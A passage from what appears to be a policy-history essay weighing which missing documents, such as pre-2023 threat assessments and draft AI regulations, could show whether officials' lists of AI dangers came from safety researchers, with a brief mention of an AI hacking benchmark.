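Several missing documents could change this conclusion. The most valuable would be classified threat assessments from before 2023. If an intelligence agency warned in 2021 that chatbots might coach novice poisoners, and recommended limiting their release, the verdict on weapons would have to change. Early drafts of the 2023 order and of the EU Act's recitals would show whether officials had listed the dangers themselves before they saw the researchers' lists. The NSA's threshold might turn out to be original or copied from the companies' tests. Private firms were already building similar tests. Axios' *AI's hacking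 skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a benchmark of realistic attacks released in late June by Irregular, a testing company that works with both AI developers and governments.

The best comparison would be a country whose officials had never met a safety researcher. China is a doubtful example, because some of its leading computer scientists have been signing joint statements on AI dangers with Western colleagues since 2023.
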